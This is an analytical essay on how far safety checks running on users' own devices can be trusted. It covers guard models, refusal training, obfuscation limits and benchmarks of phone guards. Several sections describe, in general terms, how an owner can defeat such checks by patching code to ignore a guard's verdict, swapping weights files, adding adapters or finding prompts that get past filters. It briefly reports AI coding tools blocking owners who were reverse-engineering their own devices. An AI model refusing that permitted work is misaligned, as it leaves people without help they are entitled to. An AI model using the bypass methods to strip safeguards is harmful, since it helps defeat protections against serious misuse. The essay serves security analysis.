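# Why safety checks running on user-controlled hardware cannot be fully trusted

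## Which AI safety checks run on phones and laptops, and who controls them?

AI safety checks are controls that stop an AI system from acting on certain requests or returning certain outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon. Most people have encountered them in chatbots that run in a company's data centre, but AI models now also run on users' phones and laptops, and some of the safety checks run there too. A local check is one that runs on the user's device, using code and data stored there.

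Most local checks are either guard models or trained refusals. A guard model is a classifier, separate from the main model, that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or not. Refusal training teaches the main model to decline certain requests, so the check is part of that model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

A safety check on a phone or laptop consists of programs and files, so the device's owner, meaning the person with full control of it, can change the check or the operating system it runs on. Only some owners want the check to work.

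### Why models run on the device, and which ones do

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, gives the usual reasons for running a model locally. Sensitive data stays on the phone, answers come sooner because nothing travels to a server and back, and the features work without a connection. Google makes the same case to phone owners in *About Android AICore*, a help page about the Android service that runs its local models. Google also tells developers that a prompt costs less to answer if it never reaches a server.

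Apple builds its language models into the operating system. In June 2026 it announced two that run on the device, AFM 3 Core with 3 billion parameters (individual weights) and AFM 3 Core Advanced with 20 billion. The larger model would take up too much of a consumer device's working memory, so it stays in flash storage and each request uses only 1 to 4 billion of its parameters. It runs only on Apple's most capable chips. The announcement does not include a count of devices.

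Apple devices also carry many small, little-known models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a census of the models Apple ships, counted 320 model files on one virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. Some filter text messages, and others rank search results or manage power.

McCullough (2026) reported in *Gemma 4*, an April post on Google's blog for Android developers, that Gemini Nano, the standard local model on Android, was on more than 140 million devices. That figure covers the older versions. Gemini Nano 4 came out later that year. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* that at the end of August it ran on seven phone models: four in Google's Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables.

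Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, a family of open models whose weights Google publishes under the Apache licence, which lets anyone download, run and alter them. The small variants, E2B and E4B, fit on a phone. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of E2B, made for the chip in Pixel phones, that brings offline trip planning and smart-home control to the Pixel 10. Close relatives of the same model therefore reach people both inside a system service that Google maintains and as a file that anyone can copy, and this difference matters for the safety checks.

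Microsoft's Recall, a prominent local feature on Windows laptops, keeps snapshots of the screen and builds a searchable index from them. Chung and Badhe (2026) audited its public documentation, along with Apple's and Google's, in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. Laptops also run open models as ordinary programs. McCullough describes how Gemma 4 can help a programmer write Android apps while the model and all its computation stay on the programmer's own computer.

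### One request, from the app to the answer

Suppose someone asks a messaging app to draft a reply to a message. The app combines the message with the developer's instructions, such as to keep the reply short and friendly, and passes both to the operating system.

*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes the next steps on Android. AICore runs the prompt through an input filter, and the main model then writes a draft. Google trained this model for safety. The model may also use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour without changing the base model's file. Google uses adapters to fit Gemini Nano to particular apps, and it includes safety examples in their training so that this does not weaken what the model learned earlier. An output filter evaluates the draft before AICore passes the result to the app.

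Apple also uses guard models, which it calls guardrails, to screen both input and output. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, explains that the input check covers the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and any tool calls, which are requests from the model to other software. The output check is also meant to catch harmful answers to prompts worded to slip past the input check.

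When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error instead of text, and the developer's code handles it from there. Apple suggests ignoring the error if the user didn't ask for the feature to run, and showing a message or offering an alternative if the user is waiting for an answer. Developers can also add their own checks, such as a list of forbidden keywords or a classifier they train. These checks are entirely inside the app, and the app's code alone determines what happens with the results.

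The guardrail and the model's own refusals are separate checks, so one can allow a prompt that the other blocks. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple staff member says that developers may turn the guardrails off in some cases, but that the model may still refuse. The developer of a health app described an example in 2026, in a thread that begins with the words *Foundation Models*. The app wrote short summaries of a user's own glucose and menstrual-cycle data, and it had worked for months. After an update to a test version of iOS 27, every prompt failed on the same device with the same code. When the developer tried the more permissive guardrail setting, the guard model let the prompts through, but the main model still refused. This is one person's report about unfinished software, but it shows the two checks giving different results on the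 same prompts.

It also shows how little of the path the app's developer controls. Both companies still hold the developer responsible for the outcome, Apple in its talk and Google in *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, its guide to the tools apps use to reach Gemini Nano.

### Where the parts sit and who updates them

Apple ships its on-device language model with the operating system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the model changed when people installed iOS 26.4 and again when they installed iOS 27. Apple also revised the guardrails in February 2026 to block fewer harmless requests. Agyemang and colleagues describe three ways Apple delivers small models more generally. Some are stored in the system volume, the protected part of storage that holds the operating system, and change only when the operating system does. Others come as separate packages, and the device downloads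 the rest on demand and stores them outside the system volume. In all three cases Apple, rather than the user, ships and updates the models.

Google can replace an AICore model without waiting for a system update. AICore makes the switch in the background and keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one has problems. AICore has no direct access to the internet, so a separate open-source component fetches the files. Most other software on the phone cannot communicate with AICore, and Google must release a full Android update to change which system packages can.

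The developer controls the app, including its instructions and the code that responds to a block, and updates it through an app store. The developer also chooses the model. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), Apple announced that apps can now run other models, locally or on a server, through the same programming interface as its own. Two apps that look alike may therefore use models with quite different refusal training.

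An open model such as Gemma 4 is the simplest case. Once the model file is on a laptop, the laptop's owner decides whether to change or replace it. Google can publish a safer version, but it cannot replace the copies people already have.

### What an owner can do to a check

Laptop buyers usually have administrator rights from the first day, but phone makers withhold full administrative control by default. Gaining that control is called rooting, or jailbreaking on iPhones.

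Agyemang and colleagues describe what each level of access permits on an Apple device. An ordinary app can feed inputs to the system's models but cannot modify them. Someone with root access can read every model file and change files outside the system volume. The system volume is read-only while the device runs, and the device verifies a cryptographic seal on it at every start, so alterations do not survive a restart. Someone who also controls the startup process can suspend these protections. Gaining such access may be hard, and Agyemang and colleagues ran their jailbroken copy of iOS 26.1 on a virtual device, not on a production iPhone.

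An owner with enough access has several ways to change what a local assistant does.

After a guard model gives its verdict, the program's code shows the answer if the verdict is "allowed" and an error if it is "blocked". An owner who patches the program, altering its instructions so that it ignores the verdict, disables the check even though the guard model still works. Refusal training produces no separate verdict, so this kind of patch leaves the model's own refusals in place.

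Replacing a weights file means putting a different set of learned numbers where the program looks for the original. If the new file holds a model that never went through refusal training, the refusals are gone, but the app looks the same as before. A guard model's weights file can be replaced in the same way.

Adding an adapter is the lightest change. *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, likens an adapter to a list of differences from the original weights. Apple's adapters took up tens of megabytes in 2024, compared with several gigabytes for a full model. Software can add, remove or stack them. Apple and Google use adapters to make a model better at proofreading or summarizing, but an adapter can also change which requests a model declines. The base model file stays the same, so comparing it with the original would not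 reveal the adapter.

The owner of a device running an open model doesn't need root access or a patched program to bypass safety checks, because they chose the model file and the software that runs it and can replace either one.

### What changes when the model runs on a server

In a cloud service, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the phone gathers the user's text, image or sound, sends a request and displays the reply. The model's files, the computation and all the intermediate steps stay on the company's machines. People do find wordings that get past a filter, which is a real weakness of cloud models. But users cannot delete the filter or replace the model's weights just by sending inputs, and the company can correct a failure for everyone at once.

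A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of requests and close the account of someone who abuses the service. Developers of local models give up this oversight on purpose. Zhang and Couque present it as a merit of AICore that it stores no record of inputs or outputs, and this does protect the owner's privacy. But it also means that when a local check fails, or the owner removes it, others may never find out.

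Many assistants use both local and server models. Apple, for example, runs local models on its devices and larger ones on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and a single app can switch from a local model to a server model in the middle of a task. The device's owner might then fully control the checks on one step but have almost no control over the checks on the next.

### Protecting the owner and restraining the owner

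SafetyCore is an Android system service that classifies content on the device and powers the sensitive content warnings in Google's messaging app. In *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, Google explains that the service runs only when an app asks it to classify something and that the results never go to Google. Google recommends keeping it installed, but an owner who removes it loses only the warnings. The scam detection that AICore supports works the same way.

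When a local model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the device's owner may be the person the check has to stop. That owner would benefit from removing the check, and other people would be harmed if it failed.

The two cases can use identical technology, but they differ in who wants to get past the check and what that person can reach. A scammer who writes to a stranger's phone is what Agyemang and colleagues call a remote adversary, someone who can only supply content, and they rank this as the weakest position. The scammer's access to a local filter is much like a user's access to a cloud model. An owner who wants a forbidden answer, however, controls the machine the filter runs on.

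The user of a device is not always its owner. Chung and Badhe count employers and parents among a device's administrators, along with the user. On a locked-down office laptop or a child's phone, a check can restrain the user on behalf of whoever controls the machine, and it may hold quite well because the user lacks the access needed to change it. Chung and Badhe exclude attackers with root access from their audit. That is reasonable for a check that protects the owner, but a check meant to restrain the owner has to work against someone with that access.

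## Why can a program not protect itself from the owner of the machine?

A check that restrains the owner has to work on a machine the owner controls. The classic account of what makes a security check trustworthy assumes that the people being checked do not control the machine. It dates from a time when many people shared one computer and none of them owned it.

### The reference monitor and the machine it assumes

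In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, reported that existing computers were not secure against a malicious user, meaning someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Without the third condition, nobody could know that the mechanism works in every case.

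Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and the hardware suspended the memory check while most of the operating system ran, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely and security teams had already broken into it.

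A guard model that takes the monitor's place on a laptop is not tamper-proof, because an owner with enough access can rewrite its file or the code around it. It is also not always invoked, because the owner can run the main model from a program that never calls the guard model. Under Anderson's rule, any program that runs without the check counts as part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and verified as well. On the owner's machine, that would include the operating system and every tool with administrator rights, even tools the owner wrote.

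A guard model also fails the third condition, whether it runs on a laptop or on a server, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers and nobody can test it on every possible prompt. Ownership does limit the value of any verification, because a proof about a guard model holds only for the copy the developer examined, and the owner may be running a different one.

Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes physical security for the computer, its terminals and its storage. An air base can provide this with locks and guards, but a phone has no such protection against its owner. Researchers use the term "man-at-the-end attacker" for someone who controls the machine running the protected program. Anderson's malicious user could only send programs to a computer in someone else's building, while a man-at-the-end attacker can stop the program halfway, read its memory,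 change something and start again, as often as they like.

### Everything the owner needs is on the device

Write M(x) for the main model's answer to a prompt x. Write G for the guard model, which returns 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "blocked". The program that the developer ships, P, works like this:

P(x) = M(x) if G(x, M(x)) = 1, and an error message otherwise.

An owner who wants unchecked answers wants M. The device already has it, for these reasons:

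1. To answer any allowed prompt, the processor has to compute M, so M's weights must be in memory in a form the processor can use.
2. If the developer encrypts the weights in storage, the device has to decrypt them before use, so it must hold the key or receive it.
3. M does not depend on G. The verdict determines what happens to an answer and plays no part in producing it.
4. The device therefore holds all of M, and M is what remains of P when someone takes G away.

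An owner who controls the operating system can read the program's memory and choose which of its instructions run. The only thing the owner may lack is knowledge of where to look.

A developer could try to counter step 3 by making M depend on G, for example by keeping M's weights encrypted until the guard model approves a prompt. But the guard model has to approve harmless prompts, and once it approves one, the machine holds the decrypted weights. The owner has to do more work to extract them, but still has access to everything needed to do so.

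Refusal training is a better challenge to step 3, because the owner has to change the model M itself to remove it. But the owner can do this, because M's weights are on a machine the owner controls.

The argument fails if the owner cannot reach some part of M, either because it is on a server or because it is in hardware that the owner's operating system cannot read. Around 2000, the security writer Bruce Schneier came to much the same view about copy protection in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*. His imaginary attacker controls her computer, so she can study a program as it runs and disable its security code. The manufacturer can only make this harder. Schneier allowed a partial exception for secure hardware, which he hoped would slow professionals down by a few years.

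### Can the developer hide how the program works?

Even if the device holds everything, the developer can hope that the owner won't find it. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. Programmers have done this by hand and with tools for decades. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether any method could do it perfectly.

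"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" defines a perfectly obfuscated program as a virtual black box. Anything that someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also efficiently compute by sending inputs to the original and reading its outputs. Having the code would give no advantage over using the program through a website.

Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for all programs. A simplified version of the proof uses three secret random strings, a, b and c, each 128 bits long, and this program:

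Q(x) = b if x = a; c if x is itself a program that returns b when given a; and nothing otherwise.

Someone who can only send inputs to Q has to guess a 128-bit string to learn anything, and even a trillion guesses succeed with a probability below one in 10^26. But anyone with a copy of Q can run Q with Q's own code as the input. Because Q is a program that returns b when given a, it then outputs the secret c. Obfuscation does not prevent this, because any scrambled version that behaves the same as Q will give the same result.

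The full theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, only has to hide a single bit, or may produce a program that only approximately matches the original. Barak and colleagues also built encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual standards, but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that encrypts or signs with it. No general tool for hiding keys in software can therefore offer a black-box guarantee.

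The theorem shows that no obfuscation method works for every program, not that software protection is impossible, as people sometimes assume. It leaves open whether some method could hide a particular guard model. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that programs like Q are contrived, and they say that weaker forms of obfuscation might still be useful for protecting software. In a separate essay for non-specialists, Barak complains about "fuzzy" security, where nobody has defined what a method is supposed to achieve. He writes that practical obfuscation worked that way: someone builds an obfuscator, an industry uses it, someone breaks it, and then they build another.

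Indistinguishability obfuscation, one of the weaker goals in the 2001 paper, has since become a large field. Take two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. If one of them is scrambled this way, no efficient test can determine which of the two it was. This can hide a key. Suppose one version of a program uses key A, and another version behaves identically but uses only key B. The scrambled program cannot reveal key A, because that would show that it didn't come from the version with only key B.

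The first plausible construction of indistinguishability obfuscation appeared in 2013. It and its early successors relied on new mathematical assumptions, several of which turned out to be false. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that needs only four assumptions, all of which cryptographers had studied for other purposes. One of them, learning with errors, is roughly that linear equations are very hard to solve when their answers contain small random errors.

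This kind of obfuscation is probably possible, but nobody can use it yet. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls the running time of such schemes "literally galactic". It grows with more than the tenth power of the security parameter, which cryptographers usually set at 100 or 120. A newer scheme, Diamond iO, is much faster but depends on less tested assumptions. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, published in July, Buterin (2026) still judged it infeasible, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from some uses. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a team trying to make obfuscation practical, lists the work as 10% complete.

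### Ignoring a verdict without understanding it

If obfuscation research succeeds, a developer could use it to keep the machine's owner from learning how the guard model classifies prompts. But the owner could still patch the surrounding program to ignore the model's output.

Digital audio tape had the same weakness. The recorder stored a mark with each recording to show whether it was a copy, and could use that mark to block copies of copies. This worked only as long as every manufacturer built recorders that checked the mark and blocked the copying.

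To avoid this, the developer would have to seal M and G together so that only checked answers come out. A perfect black box would achieve this, leaving the owner in about the same position as the user of a cloud model. This is the only purely software way around the argument above, but it would require obfuscating a whole language model with billions of parameters, using methods that are still too slow for much smaller programs. The theorem also rules out a general method that guarantees a perfect black box, so the developer would need a proof for this particular program.

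Even then, the owner would have an advantage over a cloud user. As Vitalik Buterin points out, an obfuscated program cannot stop someone from copying it. It therefore cannot keep a reliable count of failed attempts, because the owner can always go back to an earlier copy. A cloud company can close an account after the hundredth request for a forbidden answer, but an obfuscated program cannot enforce such a limit on its owner.

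### How long hidden keys have lasted

Companies that need to hide a key in software, such as in payment apps and copy protection, use white-box cryptography. A white-box implementation of a cipher is supposed to keep its key secret from someone who can read and run all of the code. Firms keep their designs secret, so the best public evidence of how well this works comes from a series of contests called WhibOx.

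In the first contest, in 2017, designers posted source code for AES, the standard cipher, with a 128-bit key of their choice hidden inside. Other contestants tried to extract the keys. They broke all 94 entries, 81 of them in less than a day. The best entry lasted 28 days, and the next two lasted 12 and 11. Contestants made 877 successful breaks in total, an average of more than nine per entry, so most of these failures were not the work of one exceptional person.

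The University of Luxembourg team that won in 2017 won again two years later. WhibOx (2019) lists it with 3,308 points, against 728 for the runner-up, so the designers' skill clearly matters. For the third contest, WhibOx (2021), the organisers switched from AES to digital signatures and asked designers to hide a signing key. They kept that focus in the fourth, WhibOx (2024).

The 2017 result is strong evidence about public designs but weaker evidence about commercial ones, because contestants had the source code, which a company would not give out, and a company can change its design with every release. But hiding a 16-byte key is easier than protecting a whole language model, and the contestants had to recover that key exactly, while an owner who only wants to ignore a safety check's verdict doesn't need to recover a key at all.

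### Why one break serves everyone

Few device owners could win a contest like that. Schneier writes that almost any protection stops the average user but none stops a skilled attacker. However, a skilled attacker can write a point-and-click tool that lets the average user break the protection too. Schneier mentions that unprotected copies of a Stephen King e-book appeared within two days of its copy-protected release in 2000.

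In a 2002 paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers used "darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from file-sharing services and copied discs to passwords sent by email. They looked at ways to shut it down and found these likely to be ineffective, according to LWN's news report from the time, *Microsoft examines the Darknet*. They expected the darknet to have setbacks but not to disappear.

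If they are right, a protection that only a few people can break can still stop almost no one, because everyone else can get the result from those few. For a local check, that result might be a patched app, a changed weights file or an adapter.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a check runs on 100 million devices, one owner in a million can remove it, and 1% of owners want to. If ability and desire are unrelated, only about one of the 100 owners able to remove the check will do it for their own use. But if that person publishes a tool, all one million owners who want to remove the check can do so.

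If each of the 100 has a 5% chance of publishing in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If the developer makes the check much harder to remove, so that only 10 people can do it, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Over three years, the probability for those 10 is about 79%.

These figures assume that one tool works on every device and survives updates. Fewer devices are exposed if each phone model needs its own tool or if updates keep breaking the old one. Many phone owners would also have to root their phones first. If a million devices are exposed, many of their owners may only want to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. But if the forbidden answer could help someone kill a large number of people, the developer has to worry about the first 100 owners even if none of them ever publishes anything.

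### The reply from cost and delay

Security engineers have a good answer to much of this, which is that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. *Protection of Information*, a summary of Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's design principles, calls this the work factor. Breaking in only has to be hard enough to deter the intruder. On this view, it matters little that an owner could remove a check if hardly any owner would go to the trouble.

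In the example, that holds for owners who have to do the work themselves. Once a tool is public, the first person has already done most of the work, and everyone else only has to download the tool and accept some risk. A stronger check therefore mostly gives the developer more time before a usable tool appears.

Delaying the removal of a check can be very useful, depending on what the check protects. A publisher that makes most of its money soon after a release may be satisfied with protection that lasts a few weeks. It is harder to say how long protection needs to last for an AI model, because a copy without refusals keeps working for as long as someone has it. Delay helps if something else improves in the meantime, for example if software makers fix the flaws that the model could help an attacker exploit.

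A developer who relies on this reply should have evidence for it. The simplest evidence would be a record, over many releases, of how many days passed before a working bypass tool became public. A rise in the price of a bypass after each new protection would also help, as would a count of how many devices run altered software once a tool is out. The best evidence would show whether fewer people did the harmful thing while the check held, or whether they just switched to another model. Games offer measurements of both the value of delay and the cost of cheating.

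The absence of a known break is poor evidence that a check is strong, because nobody may have cared enough to try breaking it. Anderson pointed out that when the "tiger teams" of the 1970s tried and failed to break into a computer, nobody knew whether the system was secure. Barak adds that ordinary testing helps little, because an attacker deliberately looks for the strange inputs that testers did not think of.

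This work may also be getting easier. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) relays a November report that two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, had begun to block owners who were reverse-engineering their own devices, so owners had evidently found the tools useful for this. If AI help raised the share of capable owners from one in a million to one in 100,000, the 100 people in the example would become 1,000, and delays measured before such help existed would overstate how long the same protection lasts now.

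## What does a guard model guarantee when the owner can change it?

The developers of a guard model usually publish how many harmful requests it catches, how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake, and how long it takes. They measure these with the guard running as they built it. A company can keep it that way on its own servers, but on a user's phone or laptop, the published results apply only if the owner hasn't changed the guard.

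### Fitting a guard model on a phone

A guard on a server can have 7 or 8 billion parameters. A phone has much less memory, and the main model already takes up a lot of it.

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta made an early guard for phones by shrinking a 2.8-gigabyte language model to 440 megabytes. Meta removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the rest, and stored most of the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization). The guard only has to output "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of a harm category, so Meta also cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 word pieces to 20. It was then trained to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters. On a Motorola phone, it started answering within 2.5 seconds. In Meta's internal test, it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless examples in English and 13.5% in German, while the larger guard wrongly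 flagged 4.0% in English.

LiteLMGuard is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (*LiteLMGuard*, 2025) built it because they had seen small quantized models answer plainly harmful questions. Three of the seven small models they tested on phones answered more than 80% of undisguised harmful requests.

LiteLMGuard labels each prompt as answerable or not answerable before the main model receives it, but does not check the main model's output. To get training data, Nakka and colleagues took 61 categories of harm from an existing list and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 questions it could answer and 20 it could not in each category. This produced 2,440 prompts, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. They trained seven kinds of classifier on these prompts and kept the best, a version of the small language model ELECTRA, which labelled 97.75% of test prompts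 correctly. The classifier therefore learned what to block from GPT-4o's examples of what it would refuse.

Nakka and colleagues tested the guard on phones with 170 harmful instructions from two public collections, presented as plain requests and in two disguised forms known to work against larger models. The guard reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. With that reduction, a model that would otherwise answer 80 of 100 harmful requests would answer about 10. The check took about 135 milliseconds per prompt, averaged over three phones.

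These are good results for such a small model. But both collections contain only harmful instructions, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%. The evidence that LiteLMGuard lets harmless prompts through comes from the researchers' own dataset, where it wrongly blocked fewer than 3% of them.

### Guarding an agent that operates the phone

Some AI agents can now operate a phone by reading the screen, tapping buttons and typing. An agent can take harmful actions, such as sending money to the wrong person, and an attacker may cause them by placing text on the screen. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard model with about 2 billion parameters that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

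MobileGrail receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. Three steps are often too few, so the model also updates a short written record at every step. The record lists what the user has authorised, which instructions came from elsewhere, and what the agent has done.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel, whose number is in a WhatsApp chat. The agent reads the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. It enters the amount at step 7, taps "Send" at step 8 and taps "Confirm" at step 9. Only step 9 moves money, so only that step is correctly labelled "unsafe". But from step 6 onwards, the agent's actions no longer follow from the user's request. MobileGrail therefore has a separate "block" label, which it may use at any point from step 6 and must use by step 9.

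Earlier guards for phone agents could flag a step only as "unsafe". To stop an attack early, they had to apply that label to early steps, sometimes even to opening an app, so they also blocked harmless tasks that included the same steps. When Zhang and colleagues tested one of these guards, OS-Sentinel, it interrupted 57.1% of harmless tasks.

MobileGrail's training environment has 32 apps that record the effect of every action, so a label can depend on what actually happened, such as whether money left an account. The model first learned to imitate a much larger one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 21,605 steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusted when it blocks an action. Blocking the step that does the harm earned 2 points, and allowing it lost 2. Earlier steps where a block was already justified earned nothing either way. At all other steps, allowing the action earned 1 point and blocking it lost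 1.

Zhang and colleagues then tested MobileGrail on 210 recorded tasks that ended in harm, each paired with a harmless task. It stopped 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same base model with detailed instructions but no extra training. MobileGrail blocked too early in 5.2% of cases, compared with 58.6% for the base model. It interrupted 15.7% of the harmless tasks.

In a live test with 110 tasks, the guard reduced fully successful attacks on an agent from 13 to 3. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because it receives an explanation after each block and can continue the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that the guard interrupts midway still counts as partly successful.

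A compressed version of MobileGrail took a median of 4.7 seconds per step on a recent phone chip, slightly less than Gemini 3.8 Flash took over the network. But this version had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and it stopped 71.4% of violations. The fastest version is therefore not the most accurate one, and it would still add about 47 seconds to a ten-step task.

### Four things the guard depends on

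A guard model on a phone has an effect only if it receives the same input as the main model or agent and its weights are the ones the developer trained. Its verdict must also reach the rest of the program unchanged, and the program must act on it.

Huang and colleagues sort attackers on phone AI by what they can control. An input-level adversary controls the data that goes into the model and nothing else. A model-level adversary can get at the model file, and an execution-level adversary can observe or interfere with the process that loads and runs the model. These types match the four conditions fairly well:

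| What the guard depends on | Adversary who can interfere | User of an unmodified phone | Owner with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its input | Input-level | Chooses the prompt | Chooses everything the program passes to the guard |
| Its weights | Model-level | Cannot change them | Can read and replace them |
| Its verdict | Execution-level | Cannot change it | Can change it |
| The code that acts on the verdict | Execution-level | Cannot change it | Can change or remove it |

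The match is looser for execution-level adversaries. Huang and colleagues mostly consider attackers who want to steal a model or private data from memory, but the same access is enough to change a guard model's verdict.

Even someone with no special access can look for a prompt that the guard misjudges. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*, researchers at RSAC, the security conference organizer, got past the filters on Apple's local model in 76 of 100 attempts, and Apple then added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

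An owner can influence a guard through more than the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested how much MobileGrail relies on its record of what the user has authorised. They used 35 pairs of tasks in which the agent performs the same action, once with the user's permission and once without, so the guard has to allow one and block the other. The full model got both right in 22 pairs, compared with only 7 for a version trained without the record. Anyone who can edit that record therefore has a good deal of control over the verdict, even if the weights are intact.

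**Weights.** In 2025, researchers showed that they could extract the classifier behind SafetyCore's image warnings and make its protection ineffective.

In MobileGrail, an "unsafe" label always leads to a block. The software around the model enforces this rule, so it holds only as long as nobody changes that software. Nakka and colleagues built a chat app that could turn LiteLMGuard on and off, because they needed answers with and without it, and the main models worked when it was off.

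Nakka and colleagues describe a threat in which someone publishes an open model with a hidden weakness that appears when it is quantized. A user downloads the model, notices that it answers anything, and gradually starts asking for worse things. LiteLMGuard can stop this user as long as they keep using an app that includes it, but someone who can choose their own model file can usually switch to an app without the guard.

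Huang and colleagues consider input-level attacks less practical on phones because the user normally controls what goes into the model, and an outsider has to get past that user. Model-level attacks are often more practical because an attacker can install the app on their own phone and study its files. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone but harder on anyone else's. This assessment assumes that the attacker and the user are different people. When a guard has to restrain the phone's owner, the owner is the attacker, who already controls the input and can carry out the other two kinds of attack on their own phone, where they are easiest.

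### What existing defences protect

Huang and colleagues conclude that the existing defences for local models give only partial protection and add significant overhead. They describe four kinds: scrambling the model file, tying the model to one app, marking it so that the developer can recognise copies, and running it in an isolated part of the processor.

DynaMO, a tool that obfuscates models by scrambling them, cut the share of weights an attacker could recover from 98.76% to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory. Huang and colleagues think it still has the usual limit of obfuscation, because the device has to run the model.

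Tying a guard model to its app protects the model only if the owner leaves the protecting code unchanged. MMGuard, for example, makes a model useless without a key derived from the app's signature, and it checks the model file for changes when the app starts. A swapped guard model would fail this check. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 Android apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's loading time. But the check runs on the owner's phone, so the owner can change it, just like the code that acts on the guard's verdict. The owner could also change any further check added to protect this one.

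Watermarking hides a mark in a model so its developer can later show that someone copied it. This may help in an ownership dispute, but it doesn't keep a guard running. Isolated hardware is the only one of the four that can put part of the computation beyond the owner's control, and Huang and colleagues found no widely adopted way for app developers to run their models in it.

Much of this research is about protecting the developer's property. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on attacks and defences for models that run on users' devices. About a quarter of the attack papers were about intellectual property, mainly model theft, compared with half of the defence papers. None of the defence papers addressed inputs designed to mislead a model, which were the subject of about a third of the attack papers.

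For a guard model, these priorities are nearly reversed. A developer may not mind if people copy the guard. Meta, for example, gives Llama Guard away. But the developer does need the guard to classify difficult inputs correctly and the program to act on the result. A defence against theft doesn't stop an owner from ignoring that result. Most of the research that Huang and colleagues reviewed was on image classifiers, so its figures may not apply to guards that classify text.

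### How a benchmark score depends on the guard running

Let r be the share of harmful requests that the guard catches when it is running. Let m be the share of all harmful requests that come from devices where it is off, whether the owner removed it, bypassed it or installed an app without one. The guard can only act on the remaining 1 − m, so:

share of harmful requests blocked = r(1 − m)

A benchmark measures r. This equals the share blocked only if m is zero, and otherwise the share blocked is lower.

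Suppose the guard is off on 1% of devices, and those devices send 60% of all harmful requests. If the guard catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks (r = 0.95), it blocks 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of all harmful requests. Its developer could still truthfully say that it catches 95% of harmful requests in testing and runs on 99% of devices.

If modified devices make up 1% of all devices but send 60% of harmful requests, each sends, on average, about 150 times as many as an unmodified device. That difference is large but not absurd, because most people never ask their phone for help with a serious crime, and those who want to have the most reason to remove the guard. If modified devices sent no more harmful requests than others, m would be 0.01 and the guard would block 94%. The developer therefore learns little from the number of modified devices without also knowing what their owners use them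 for.

When m is large, a better classifier helps very little. In the example, raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 would be a big achievement, but it would only increase the share blocked from 38% to 39.6%. Reducing m from 0.6 to 0.5, with r still at 0.95, would increase the share to 47.5%.

Developers can measure r whenever they like, but it is hard to see how they could measure m. Local models often run without logging prompts, and a modified app can send its developer false reports. The formula also weights all harmful requests equally. If the people who remove the guard also make the most dangerous requests, the share of harm the guard prevents is smaller than the share of harmful requests it blocks.

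If the guard protects the owner, m may be close to zero, because few owners have a reason to turn it off. MobileGrail could then stay close to its 76.2% score in practice. The main risk is that delays and mistaken blocks annoy owners enough that they turn it off. If a fifth of owners did so and attackers targeted everyone equally, the share of violations stopped would fall to 0.762 × 0.8, or about 61%. MobileGrail interrupted 15.7% of harmless tasks, which is probably a higher rate than owners would see in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues designed those tasks to resemble the harmful ones.

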